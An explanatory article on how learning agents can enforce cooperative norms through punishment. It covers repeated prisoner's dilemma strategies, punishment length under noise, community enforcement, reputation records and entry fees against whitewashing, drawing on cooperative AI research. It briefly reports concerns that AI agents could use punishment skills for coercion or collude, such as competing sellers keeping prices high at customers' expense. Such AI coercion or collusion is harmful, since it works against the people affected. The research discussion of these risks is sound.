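# Punishment as a Means of Enforcing Norms Among Learning Agents

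## Social dilemmas, learning agents and the cooperative AI agenda

A norm is a standard of behaviour that members of a group, or an institution, enforce by penalising violations. People follow norms when they fish a shared lake, repay a loan or wait in a queue, partly because somebody will object if they do not. Computer scientists have worked on norms for artificial agents since the 1990s, at first mostly as constraints that a designer built in. More recently, researchers have studied learning agents, which are programs that adjust their behaviour according to the rewards it brings them, to find out whether they can enforce a cooperative norm by punishing whoever breaks it.

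Agents with different owners need norms wherever they share a resource. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) gives the low-stakes example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. One such assistant is convenient for its user, but if every diner used one, nobody could book a table.

### The prisoner's dilemma

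The restaurant case is a social dilemma: a situation in which each agent gains by defecting whatever the others do, yet all are worse off if all defect. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment, and neither can bind itself in advance. Each either cooperates or defects, and the points that a player earns depend on both choices:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
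|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Player defects** | 5 | 1 |

A player earns 5 points for defecting against a cooperator (customarily called the temptation), 3 for mutual cooperation (the reward), 1 for mutual defection, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Defecting therefore earns more whether the other player cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). But two players who both reason this way earn a total of 2 points, when they could have earned 6 by cooperating.

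Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could gain 2 points by switching to defection.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) uses a broader definition of social dilemmas. Mutual cooperation must be better for a player than mutual defection, being exploited, or an even chance of exploiting or being exploited. Players must also have some reason to defect, which may be greed (here 5 − 3 = 2) or fear of exploitation (here 1 − 0 = 1). The prisoner's dilemma has both. The definition also includes games with only fear, where cooperating is a player's best choice if they trust the other to cooperate.

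### Repetition and the threat of punishment

A player who will meet the same partner again risks losing that partner's future cooperation by defecting. In a repeated game, the players face the same choice round after round, and a strategy specifies what to do after every possible history of play. To compare streams of rewards, game theorists use a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of a reward one round later relative to the same reward now. With δ = 0.9, earning 3 points in every round forever is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + … = 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 points. The discount factor can represent a player's patience or the probability that there will be another round.

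The threat of punishment cannot sustain cooperation when players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so both players defect there. Nothing in the next-to-last round can then affect what follows, so they defect in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The theory therefore mostly concerns games with no fixed end.

The simplest punishing strategy is grim trigger, which cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. Suppose both players use it and δ is 0.9. Continued cooperation is worth 30. A player who defects gets 5 immediately and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. Defection no longer gives the higher payoff, so a pair of grim triggers is a Nash equilibrium. With these payoffs, this holds for any δ of at least one half.

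A Nash equilibrium requires players' choices to be optimal only in situations that actually arise, and when a threat succeeds, the punishment never occurs. The players could therefore be relying on a threat that nobody would carry out. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules this out by requiring each strategy to be a best reply after every possible history, including histories that the strategies would never produce. Grim trigger meets this requirement because once the other player has begun to defect forever, defecting earns 1 a round and cooperating earns nothing. The punishment still hurts the punisher, who earns 1 a round instead of the 3 that restored cooperation would bring.

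Grim trigger is one of a vast number of possible equilibria. In 1986, Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a version of what is known as the folk theorem. If the players are patient enough and see one another's moves, almost any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce is the outcome of some subgame-perfect equilibrium. The one condition on the payoffs is that each player must get more than the lowest payoff the others could hold it to, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma because a player can always defect.

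The theorem allows many outcomes besides cooperation. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works out the range for the payoffs above. Patient players can sustain 3 points each, but they can also sustain an average of 4.3 for one and 1.01 for the other. Punishment can therefore enforce a very unequal norm as well as a fair one, and saying only that two agents "reached an equilibrium" of this game rules out very few outcomes.

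### How learning agents choose

Game theorists study which strategies form an equilibrium. Reinforcement learning, which is used to train most of the agents in this field, is one way an agent might learn such a strategy. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. It aims to maximize the discounted sum of its rewards. Its policy is the rule that maps what it observes and remembers to an action.

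One family of methods works by estimating what actions are worth. In Q-learning the agent keeps a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, an estimate of the total discounted reward that follows if it takes a in s and acts as well as it can from then on. After each step it corrects the estimate:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + δ × max Q(s′, ·) − old Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, max Q(s′, ·) is the highest estimate among the actions available there, and α is a small step size. If an agent starts with all its estimates at zero, uses a step size of 0.1, and earns 5 by defecting on a cooperator, its estimate for defecting rises to 0.5. Over thousands of rounds, these corrections spread backwards, so that the estimate for an action comes to include its distant consequences as well as its immediate reward. A later punishment can lower the estimate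 for defecting only through this process.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of learning a table of values. The agent, usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each action, plays for a while. The training procedure then changes the network's parameters so that actions followed by better-than-usual returns become more probable. With either kind of method, the agent has to explore by sometimes taking actions that do not look best, because it cannot learn the value of an action it never tries. Exploration complicates punishment because a partner cannot directly tell an exploratory defection from a deliberate one.

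Training partners often come from self-play, in which an agent's opponents are copies of itself or learn alongside it. The theory of a single learner assumes an unchanging environment, in which Q-learning converges to the best policy under modest conditions. In self-play, the other agents are part of each agent's environment, and they change as they learn. Hammond and colleagues note that when several learners have partly conflicting interests, Q-learning can cycle without ever converging. An action that earned a high reward before the partners adapted to it may earn a low one afterwards. Stored experience also becomes outdated, because it records how the partners used to behave.

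No general-purpose rule removes the difficulty altogether. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no smooth, memoryless learning process in which each agent knows only its own payoffs and the others' play converges to Nash equilibrium in every game. They later showed that a rule with randomness and a memory of two rounds can reach an equilibrium in every game that has one in unrandomised strategies.

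Partners whose behavior changes as they learn are a particular obstacle to punishment. An agent learns to avoid defecting only if its partner punishes defection consistently, and no partner does so at the start of training. Consider a beginner that cooperates at random in half of all rounds, regardless of earlier rounds. Defecting against it earns an average of 3 points a round, while cooperating earns 1.5. Two beginners therefore have an incentive to learn to defect before either has learned to retaliate.

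### What one remembered bit changes

An agent can punish defection only if its policy takes past moves into account. A policy with no memory and no view of past moves acts on the same probabilities in every round, say cooperating 70 per cent of the time. A partner that defects gains 2 points when the policy cooperates and 1 point when the policy defects, or 1.7 points a round on average, and the policy still cooperates 70 per cent of the time. The partner gains by defecting whatever the percentage, so the best reply to a memoryless policy is always to defect. Two such policies can therefore be in equilibrium only at mutual defection, however patient the agents are and however long they train.

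A single bit of memory changes this. If the bit records whether either side has ever defected, the policy can cooperate until the first defection and defect in every round after it. This strategy is called grim trigger. If the bit instead records what the partner did in the last round, and the policy copies that move, the strategy is tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat is forgiving because it punishes for a limited time and then returns to cooperation.

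A learner that plays against a fixed grim trigger and can see the bit faces an ordinary two-state problem. With δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14 while the bit reads "no". Once it reads "yes", defecting is worth 10 and cooperating 9. Q-learning finds these values easily as long as the partner's rule stays fixed.

Garrido-Merchán concludes that the rate of cooperation in a repeated dilemma reflects the agents' memory and the discount factor at least as much as the learning algorithm. If one team reports cooperation from a network with memory and another reports defection from a network without it, their results compare two kinds of policy and cannot be used to rank their algorithms. The same caution applies to language models, because a record of earlier rounds in the prompt can serve as memory.

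### Existence, learning and new partners

The literature on punishment often conflates three questions that need separate answers: whether a punishing equilibrium exists, whether learning agents reach it, and whether it persists when those agents interact with partners from outside their group.

Existence is the easiest to establish, since it depends only on the game's rules, payoffs and discount factor. Tewolde's 2026 research proposal, *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, reports a theorem covering four arrangements: repetition, reputation, delegation to a mediator, and contracts that transfer payoffs. If a game has an outcome that every player strictly prefers to one of its Nash equilibria, each arrangement can sustain that outcome in subgame-perfect equilibrium. Tewolde warns that such a result does not show whether a language model will recognise the equilibrium, select it or carry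 it out correctly.

Equilibrium selection is an obstacle even in very small games. In the stag hunt, two hunters who go after a stag together earn 4 each, a hunter who goes after a hare earns 3 whatever the other does, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone earns 1. The game has two equilibria, one in which both hunt the stag and one in which both hunt hares. Garrido-Merchán calculated where two independent learners end up if they usually choose the better reply and occasionally err. As errors became rare, play settled on the hare equilibrium, which is safer but pays less, with probability 0.99995. Longer training would not have changed the result.

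The repeated prisoner's dilemma can have the same structure. Suppose that two players must each choose between grim trigger and permanent defection, with δ = 0.55. Two grim trigger players earn 6.67 each, and two defectors earn 2.22 each. When a defector meets a grim trigger player, the defector earns 6.22 and the grim trigger player 1.22. A player who considers either kind of partner equally likely therefore expects 3.94 from grim trigger and 4.22 from defection. Such a player does better to defect, even though mutual cooperation is an equilibrium and earns three times as much as mutual defection. At δ = 0.9, grim trigger does better, with an expected 19.5 against 12 for defection. Learners can thus be expected to find a punishing equilibrium only under stricter conditions than those required for one to exist.

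Agents that have learned to cooperate in self-play may still fail to cooperate with strangers, because they have adapted to each other's habits. Hammond and colleagues illustrate the problem with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, in simulated driving. They trained one on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The two models had the same goal, and the experiment involved no punishment. Punishment depends even more on shared conventions, since both sides must agree on which act was the violation and which was the penalty. Without that agreement, two agents that are both trying to enforce a norm can mistake each other's penalties for new defections and retaliate.

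Tests with the original training partners cannot detect this weakness, because the score measures how the pair performs together, not how either policy would perform with other partners. Garrido-Merchán recommends pairing agents from separate training runs and testing each agent against a population of partners it never trained with.

### The cooperative AI agenda

Much of the research on these questions is called cooperative AI. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind or the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at Oxford, proposed the field in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). They argued that much AI research had concentrated on the intelligence of individual systems, and that researchers should now also work on the ability of groups, human and artificial, to cooperate on the problems they face. The paper inspired the work of the Cooperative AI Foundation,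 according to GovAI's page on it.

Dafoe and colleagues name four capabilities that cooperation requires: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions. They place norms under institutions and distinguish them from conventions, such as driving on one side of the road, which people follow because everyone gains from matching. Norms apply where interests partly conflict, and social rewards and sanctions sustain them. Dafoe and colleagues list several open problems, including predicting which norms will work well, understanding how mixed groups of humans and machines devise and enforce them, and building agents that can apply a norm in new circumstances and with new partners.

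They also warn that punishment, though often critical to cooperation, requires the same skills as coercion. An agent that can make credible promises can also make credible threats, and one that understands its partners knows where they are vulnerable. The researchers expect broad gains in cooperative skill to do good on balance, partly because gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everybody has them, but they offer this as a hypothesis. The argument depends on the skills being widely spread, so it does not cover a single agent with an unusual capacity to punish.

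Some months earlier, Clifton had considered the subject in terms of catastrophic risk, in an agenda written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing destructive conflict between powerful AI systems. Clifton sketches a scheme in which two agents agree on a pair of cooperative policies, watch for departures from them, and switch to a punishment policy when they detect one. Grim trigger fits the scheme and is an equilibrium if detection is certain, but Clifton calls it "an extremely dangerous strategy" and suggests training more forgiving punishments. Clifton also raises the possibility that training many agents together might by itself produce something like the human readiness for costly punishment, in which people give up some of their own reward to penalise someone who has acted unfairly. The agenda leaves open what this would imply for the agents' ability to settle disputes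 peacefully.

By February 2025, researchers had built a range of methods for agents to influence one another's learning, including through rewards and sanctions. In a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and colleagues found that nearly all of this work concerned simple reinforcement learners in simple environments, and that none of it had really transferred to agents built on language models. They accept that willingness to punish defectors sustains cooperation in many settings. But they consider vengefulness, which models may pick up from human writing, a crude way to achieve this, and would prefer penalties calibrated to avoid needless losses. They also propose giving AI agents lasting identifiers, so that new partners can check an agent's past conduct. The report treats unwanted cooperation as a danger in its own right, such as when competing sellers keep prices high at their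 customers' expense.

Experiments with language-model agents have since begun to fill the gap, and Tewolde wants to make them comparable. Tewolde assumes that a platform's designer cannot choose the goals of the agents that use it, or count on their owners to instruct them to behave well. The designer can, however, change whether partners meet again, what they know of each other's past, and which agreements they can make. Tewolde therefore varies these arrangements while holding the games and models fixed, and suggests publishing a "mechanism card" for each arrangement that lists its requirements, theoretical guarantees, measured performance and observed failures. In the first such comparison, contracts did best and reputation worst. One explanation Tewolde offers for reputation's poor result is that the agents could read one another's histories but had no way to agree on a norm for judging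 them.

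## Choosing how long to punish

A designer who wants agents to enforce a norm has to decide how long each punishment should last. It should last long enough to leave a violator worse off than if it had complied, but if it lasts too long, one mistake can deprive both sides of many rounds of cooperation. The calculations below use the usual letters for the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma: T for the temptation to defect against a cooperator (5), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1) and S for cooperating with a defector (0).

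### How patient the players must be

The comparison for grim trigger at δ = 0.9 extends to any payoffs and any δ. Cooperating forever is worth R/(1 − δ) and defecting T + δP/(1 − δ), so cooperation is worth at least as much when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 1/2.

No other punishment can sustain cooperation at a lower δ than grim trigger in this game, because a player can always secure at least P by defecting. The threshold supports Garrido-Merchán's warning that the discount factor alone can change a reported rate of cooperation. Against grim trigger, defecting is worth 5.67 at δ = 0.4, compared with 5 for cooperating. At δ = 0.6, defecting is worth 6.5, compared with 7.5 for cooperating.

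Tit-for-tat requires more patient players than grim trigger does. Both deter permanent defection when δ is at least 1/2, but against tit-for-tat a player can also defect once and then cooperate, earning 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, after which the partner cooperates again. The player gains 2 now and loses 3 one round later, so tit-for-tat deters this deviation only if 3δ ≥ 2, which gives a threshold of (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3. A player who gains by doing this once also gains by repeating it, and the best deviation is to alternate between defection and cooperation. At δ = 0.6, alternating is worth 7.81, cooperating 7.5 and permanent defection 6.5. Someone who tested tit-for-tat at this δ only against a permanent defector would wrongly conclude that it deters defection.

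Now suppose that a defection leads to k rounds of mutual defection, after which both players cooperate again. The offender's best move during the punishment is to defect too, because that earns 1 instead of 0 and the punishment ends on schedule either way. The offender therefore gains T − R once and loses R − P in each of the next k rounds. The rule deters if

T − R ≤ (R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ).

With the standard payoffs both differences are 2, so the powers of δ must add up to at least 1.

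| Rounds of mutual defection | Smallest δ that deters |
|---|---|
| 1 | none below 1 |
| 2 | 0.618 |
| 3 | 0.544 |
| 4 | 0.519 |
| 5 | 0.509 |
| Forever | 0.5 |

One round of punishment is never enough, because a loss of 2 in the next round counts for less than a gain of 2 now. A single round is enough under tit-for-tat only because the offender has to cooperate during the punishment to end it, and so loses 3 rather than 2. Punishing for more than three rounds adds very little deterrence.

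Other payoffs give other lengths. Osborne (2018), in *Microeconomic Theory II, module 1 Lecture 10*, uses a temptation of 4 instead of 5, and one round of mutual defection is then enough from δ = 1/2. What matters is the ratio r = (T − R)/(R − P), which compares the gain from defecting with the loss in each round of punishment. The shortest sufficient punishment is the smallest whole number k with

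k ≥ ln(1 − r(1 − δ)/δ) / ln δ.

Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour (2026), in *Approximate perfect equilibria in finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with asymmetric players*, derive an equivalent formula for players who differ in patience or temptation. With the standard payoffs, deterring a player with δ = 0.9 requires the threat of at least two rounds of punishment, and deterring a partner with δ = 0.6 requires at least three. A designer who wants one punishment length for everyone has to set it for the player who is hardest to deter.

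Their game has a known last round, so full cooperation cannot be an exact equilibrium. They settle for an approximate one, in which no player can gain more than a fixed small amount by deviating. Under their rule, players forgive only the first defection, and only if enough rounds remain after the punishment for the victim to gain from resuming cooperation. Players punish a second defection until the end of the game. In a game of 20 rounds with δ = 0.9 and the standard payoffs, players can forgive a defection in round 15 at the latest. After a later one, they defect until the end.

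### Punishment when players make mistakes

So far we have assumed that players carry out their intentions perfectly, so a longer punishment does not lower their payoffs, because it never happens. If instead each intended cooperation turns into a defection with probability 1 per cent, the chance that at least one of two players defects by mistake in a given round is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99 per cent. A pair of grim trigger players therefore cooperates for about 50 rounds on average and then defects forever. A pair that punishes for two rounds alternates between about 50 rounds of cooperation and two of punishment, so it spends about 4 per cent of its time punishing.

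The difference is large for patient players. With δ = 0.99, uninterrupted cooperation would be worth 300, while two-round punishment yields about 291 and grim trigger about 167. Mistakes also raise the deterrence thresholds slightly, because a defector gives up cooperation that another mistake would soon have interrupted anyway.

Learning agents can defect by accident much more often than this while they explore. An agent that picks one of the two moves at random in 10 per cent of rounds will defect by accident in 5 per cent of all rounds. Under grim trigger, cooperation between two such agents would last only about ten rounds.

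Tit-for-tat breaks down in another way. After one player defects by mistake, the two take turns retaliating until another mistake either restores cooperation or leads to mutual defection. In the long run they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes and average 2.25 points a round. Murase, Hilbe and Baek (2022), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, calculated how often each of the 16 deterministic rules with a one-round memory cooperates with a copy of itself when errors are rare. Tit-for-tat cooperates half the time, and a one-round version of grim trigger almost never does.

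One repair is to retaliate less readily. A player using tit-for-two-tats waits for two defections in a row, so an isolated slip does no damage, but a partner who defects every other round is never punished. A player using generous tit-for-tat instead forgives each defection with some probability q. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) explains that this randomness lets a player be generous without becoming easy to exploit. A single defection gains the partner 2 but loses them an expected 3(1 − q) in the next round, so even a perfectly patient partner will exploit a player who forgives more than a third of defections. At exactly one third, a slip sets off an average of two retaliatory defections.

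Contrite tit-for-tat relies on a record of who was in the wrong. A player who defects against a partner in good standing loses good standing, and regains it by cooperating while the partner retaliates. The retaliation is justified, so the partner keeps its good standing, and both cooperate again after one round. This works when the players agree on what happened. If one of them misperceives a move, each may regard the other's next defection as unjustified.

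Whether generous or contrite tit-for-tat works better depends on the other players. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared them in tournaments and simulations. Generous tit-for-tat did very well against players who had not adapted to noise, and contrite tit-for-tat did even better at restoring cooperation among players who had adapted.

Under win-stay lose-shift, another well-known rule, a player repeats its last move after earning 3 or 5 and changes it after earning 0 or 1, rather than copying the other player. It therefore cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round. If one player defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then both cooperate again. In Murase and colleagues' comparison, win-stay lose-shift was one of three rules that cooperated fully with themselves, and the only one of the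 three that could be a Nash equilibrium. But it punishes for only one round, so with the standard payoffs it fails to deter defection at any δ below 1.

Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017) extended it to longer punishments in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*. Under their "all-or-none" rules, a player cooperates only if both sides made the same move in each of the last k rounds, so a slip leads to k rounds of mutual defection. They proved that these rules are stable without discounting when k is at least (T − R)/(R − P). They also checked all 65,536 deterministic rules with a two-round memory, using a 1 per cent error rate and a dilemma in which cooperating means paying a cost to give the partner a larger benefit. Only 11 were stable and fully cooperative, and all of them amounted to punishing for one or two rounds, in some cases after a delay.

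Simple rules in that setting therefore almost have to punish briefly. Evidence from people mostly supports short punishment too. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) found that the successful strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with noise did not retaliate after the first defection, and that many of them returned to cooperation after punishing. In *It's the thought that counts* (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2013), cooperation rose when participants could see what their partners had intended. An agent that logs its intended moves could give its partners similar information, if it cannot falsify the log.

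### Punishing on uncertain evidence

In the previous examples the players could see a slip, but often they see only a signal that depends partly on chance. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) studied a cartel whose members cannot observe one another's output. A low price may mean that a firm produced too much or that demand was weak. Whenever the price falls below a trigger level, the firms produce competitively for a set period. These price wars occur even if nobody has cheated, but the cartel cannot abolish them because firms would then cheat.

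Suppose that players of the prisoner's dilemma cannot see each other's moves, only a shared alarm that sounds with probability 5 per cent if both cooperate and 50 per cent if one defects. A defection gains 2 points and raises the chance of punishment by 45 percentage points, so to deter it, the punishment must lower a player's payoff by at least 2/0.45 = 4.44 points. False alarms then lower each player's payoff by 0.05 × 4.44 = 0.22 points a round. At δ = 0.9, deterrence takes four rounds of mutual defection, compared with two when moves are visible.

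A more sensitive alarm allows a milder punishment but wastes more points on false alarms. If it sounds 20 per cent of the time under cooperation and 70 per cent after a defection, a 4-point punishment is enough, but false alarms lose an average of 0.8 points a round. In a 1992 text quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), the economist David Pearce wrote that widening the range of signals that trigger punishment usually reduces efficiency, because a wider range is worse at distinguishing good behaviour from bad. The best scheme in the model the post discusses is to punish rarely and severely, with the firms either restarting the best equilibrium or beginning the worst one after each round.

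This conclusion is compatible with the case for short punishments because the two address separate choices. Noise is a reason to demand strong evidence before punishing, and then to punish no more than deterrence requires. Human players do not always follow this advice. In a laboratory test of Green and Porter's theory, *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* reports that permanent price wars described participants' behaviour better than the temporary ones the theory assumes.

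### Getting the punisher to punish

Deterrence also depends on whether the victim will carry out the threat, and under tit-for-tat the victim can do better by not retaliating. If a partner has just defected, retaliating gives the victim the payoffs 5, 0, 5, 0, …, which are worth 26.3 at δ = 0.9, while ignoring the defection and cooperating is worth 30. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a set of course notes from Northwestern University, checks every situation that can arise between two tit-for-tat players. With the payoffs used there, tit-for-tat is subgame-perfect only when δ is exactly 1/2. With the standard payoffs, the same checks show that it is not subgame-perfect at any δ.

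The notes describe a related flaw in versions of grim trigger and limited punishment that respond only to the partner's defections. The offender then keeps cooperating while the partner punishes, although defecting would give it a higher payoff. The remedy is for both players to enter the punishment phase after either one defects. An agent must therefore keep track of its own defections, including accidental ones.

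*On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) generalizes such rules as a penal code, which specifies a path for the players to follow and a punishment path for each player. Anyone who leaves the current path, including by refusing to punish or to accept punishment, triggers their own punishment. An optimal code gives each offender the worst payoff that any subgame-perfect equilibrium allows. As Fudenberg and Maskin recount, James Friedman had earlier shown that permanent reversion to a one-shot equilibrium can support any outcome that everyone prefers to that equilibrium, and Abreu showed that a highly restricted set of strategies can support every outcome that any strategies can support.

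In the prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger holds the offender to the minimum of 1 a round, so no penal code can have a lower threshold than grim trigger. In richer games, a short phase harsher than the one-shot equilibrium, followed by a return to cooperation, can do better than grim trigger. Goldlücke and Kranz (2015) developed algorithms to compute such "stick and carrot" codes for games in which players can also pay one another.

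Another objection, which subgame perfection does not answer, is that players who can talk will be tempted to renegotiate. Once a defection has happened, both would gain by agreeing to skip the punishment, and a player who expects such an agreement has no reason to fear defecting. The objection applies to every rule that punishes by mutual defection, but it is most serious for grim trigger, where skipping the punishment saves the players the most.

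The reply is to choose a punishment that the victim prefers to forgiveness. Suppose the offender must cooperate for one round while the victim defects, after which both cooperate. The victim earns 5 in that round and would earn 2 less by forgiving. The offender earns 0, but refusing would earn only 1 and restart the punishment, so the offender will accept if δ is at least 1/3. The threat deters the original defection if δ is at least 2/3. Contrite tit-for-tat prescribes this same punishment. Extending it to two rounds would lower this second threshold to 0.577, below which an offender would refuse to begin the punishment. Parilina and colleagues cite related work on "justified" punishments, where either the deviation must have harmed the other player or the punishment must benefit them.

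This answer works well when two players agree on who offended. If both claim to be the victim, each will defect and wait for the other's penance.

### When partners are strangers

An agent on a large platform may never meet the same partner twice, so other members of the community must punish defectors in the victim's place. Michihiro Kandori in 1992 and Glenn Ellison in 1994 showed that this is possible even if players know nothing about their partners' pasts. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) summarise the mechanism in *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information*. A player who meets a defector begins to defect against everyone, those partners do the same, and defection spreads until it reaches the player who started it.

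The scheme has two weaknesses. The required δ approaches 1 as the population grows, because the infection takes longer to come back to the defector. Also, a very patient player who meets a defector may prefer to keep cooperating, to slow the collapse. Kandori ruled this out by assuming a large loss from cooperating with a defector. Ellison instead made players effectively less patient, for example by dividing the game into interleaved threads so that a defection affects only later rounds of the same thread. Ellison's versions also tolerate a small amount of noise.

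With records, the community can punish the offender instead of everyone. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) studies a model in which each player carries a count of recorded defections, and cooperation is sometimes misrecorded as defection. Two players who meet cooperate if both counts are below a threshold K, and otherwise both defect. This is a tolerant form of grim trigger, in which exclusion is permanent but takes K recorded defections. A K above 1 can work with noise and changing partners, but not between two fixed partners who see every move, because the first defection would go unpunished.

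K must be high enough that accidents do not exclude almost everyone. If the system misrecords 1 per cent of cooperative moves and K is 3, a player who always meets cooperators loses good standing after 300 rounds on average. K must also be low enough that a player with a clean record cannot defect several times without risk. A player one mark short of exclusion must still be willing to defect against an excluded partner, even though doing so adds the final mark.

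The last requirement is a problem for simple records, because they don't show whether a player defected to punish or to exploit, and both kinds of defection harm the player's future equally. A player will therefore defect against bad partners but not good ones only if the immediate gain from defecting is larger against a defector than against a cooperator. With the standard payoffs the gain is smaller against a defector, 1 instead of 2, and Clark and colleagues prove that no cooperation can then survive in a strict equilibrium, meaning one in which any departure leaves a player worse off. The tolerant rule needs an even larger difference between the two gains. The condition is g < l/(1 + l), where g = (T − R)/(R − P) and l = (P − S)/(R − P). A game with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = −4 meets it, and up to 71 per cent of players can then cooperate when lives are long and noise is small.

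Punishment can also spread, because each player who punishes gets a mark on their record and may then become a target. Clark and colleagues limit this by having players with somewhat bad records cooperate with everyone. This requirement penalizes a poor record without causing more defections. The rule relies on players being unable to erase their records, which entry fees partly ensure. It counts only defections, because players could invent good deeds.

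These limits loosen if records also show whether each defection was a justified response, because players can then punish without losing their standing. However, every judgement then depends on the partners' partners, and on their partners in turn. Hübner, Schmid and colleagues (2025) prove in *Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas* that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium in every two-player social dilemma, with or without personal experience of the partner, and even if observers disagree about who did what. Their strategies fix a deviator's payoff at the same level whatever it does, so a player has no reason to deviate but also no positive reason to comply. This is a weak basis for a norm among agents that learn from differences in reward, since nothing would correct a gradual drift towards defection.

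### Memory requirements and warning signs

The rules make different demands on an agent. The thresholds below are for the standard payoffs without mistakes.

| Rule | Smallest δ that deters | What the agent observes | What it remembers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 0.5 | Both players' moves | Whether anyone has ever defected |
| Two-round punishment | 0.618 | Both players' moves | How many rounds of punishment remain |
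| Tit-for-tat | 0.667 | The partner's move | The partner's last move |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving 10 per cent | 0.741 | The partner's move | The partner's last move |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 0.667 | Both players' moves | Each player's standing |
| Win-stay lose-shift | None below 1 | Both players' moves | Whether the last two moves matched |
| Contagion | Approaches 1 in large groups | The current partner's move | Whether it has ever met a defection |
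| Tolerant trigger | None with these payoffs | Both players' records | Nothing, if the platform keeps the records |

When a punishment is too short, one of two patterns tends to appear in the log of play. Agents defect, wait out the penalty and defect again soon after cooperation resumes, or they alternate between cooperating and defecting. A Q-learning agent continues to estimate a higher value for defecting than for cooperating when its partner is cooperating. When a punishment is too long, violations are rare, but a single defection is followed by a long run of mutual defection, and cooperation declines over an episode.

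Average cooperation may be equally low whether punishment is too long or fails to deter defection, so an assessor needs to look at the sequence of moves to tell which is happening. Switching off exploration in a test also helps. If cooperation recovers when play restarts, the punishment was probably too long for the amount of noise. If agents still defect against cooperating partners, the punishment is not deterring them.

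## Charging newcomers an entry fee

An agent can escape every punishment described so far if it can freely replace its identity. In this strategy, called whitewashing, the agent defects, abandons the account that carries the bad record and returns as a newcomer. A victim that uses grim trigger then goes on punishing the abandoned identity, and a reputation system's bad record stays attached to it. Tolerant trigger rules also fail, because a whitewasher never stays long enough to collect a second mark.

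The usual remedy is to charge every newcomer an entry fee, so that agents do not benefit from dropping a bad record and rejoining as newcomers. The fee can be a payment, a deposit or a period of worse treatment.

### The smallest fee that deters

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) uses a prisoner's dilemma with smaller payoffs than those above to analyse the problem. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn 0 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator earns −1.

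Suppose members cooperate with anyone who has a clean record, and δ is 0.9. Honest membership is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A member who defects gains an extra 1 now but has to pay the fee F in the next round to return with a clean record. Whitewashing brings no net gain if δF is at least 1, which requires a fee of at least 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11. With a fee of only 1, a member who defects and rejoins every round earns 2 at first and a net 1 in each later round, which is worth 11. With a fee of 1.5, the same behaviour is worth 6.5.

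The fee must also be below 10, or no honest newcomer will join. A fee can meet both conditions only if δ is above one half. If a defection takes one extra round to appear in the record, the member can defect twice before rejoining, and the smallest sufficient fee rises to 1.9/0.81 = 2.35.

### Making newcomers pay their dues

In Friedman and Resnick's model, the system pairs players at random in every round. A fraction α of the players then leave, and the same number of newcomers replace them. Players don't know when they will leave, so 1 − α acts as the discount factor. With α = 0.1, a player stays for ten rounds on average. Everyone can see the full history of every identifier, but not who is using it.

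If identities are permanent, full cooperation can be sustained by a mild rule under which players defect against anyone who broke the rule in the previous round and cooperate with everybody else, including newcomers. If players can change identities at will, they can escape this punishment by whitewashing, or returning under a new name. A collective form of grim trigger, in which everyone defects forever after any defection, can still work because a new name offers no escape. But a single mistake then ends cooperation for the whole population. If 1,000 players each make a mistake in 1 per cent of rounds, about ten of them do so in every round. Shortening the punishment does not help, because new mistakes keep restarting it.

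Friedman and Resnick propose instead that newcomers "pay their dues". A newcomer cooperates with established players, who defect against the newcomer with a set probability. Two newcomers cooperate with each other, as do two established players. If a player breaks these rules, others always defect against that identity, so the player does better to start again as a newcomer.

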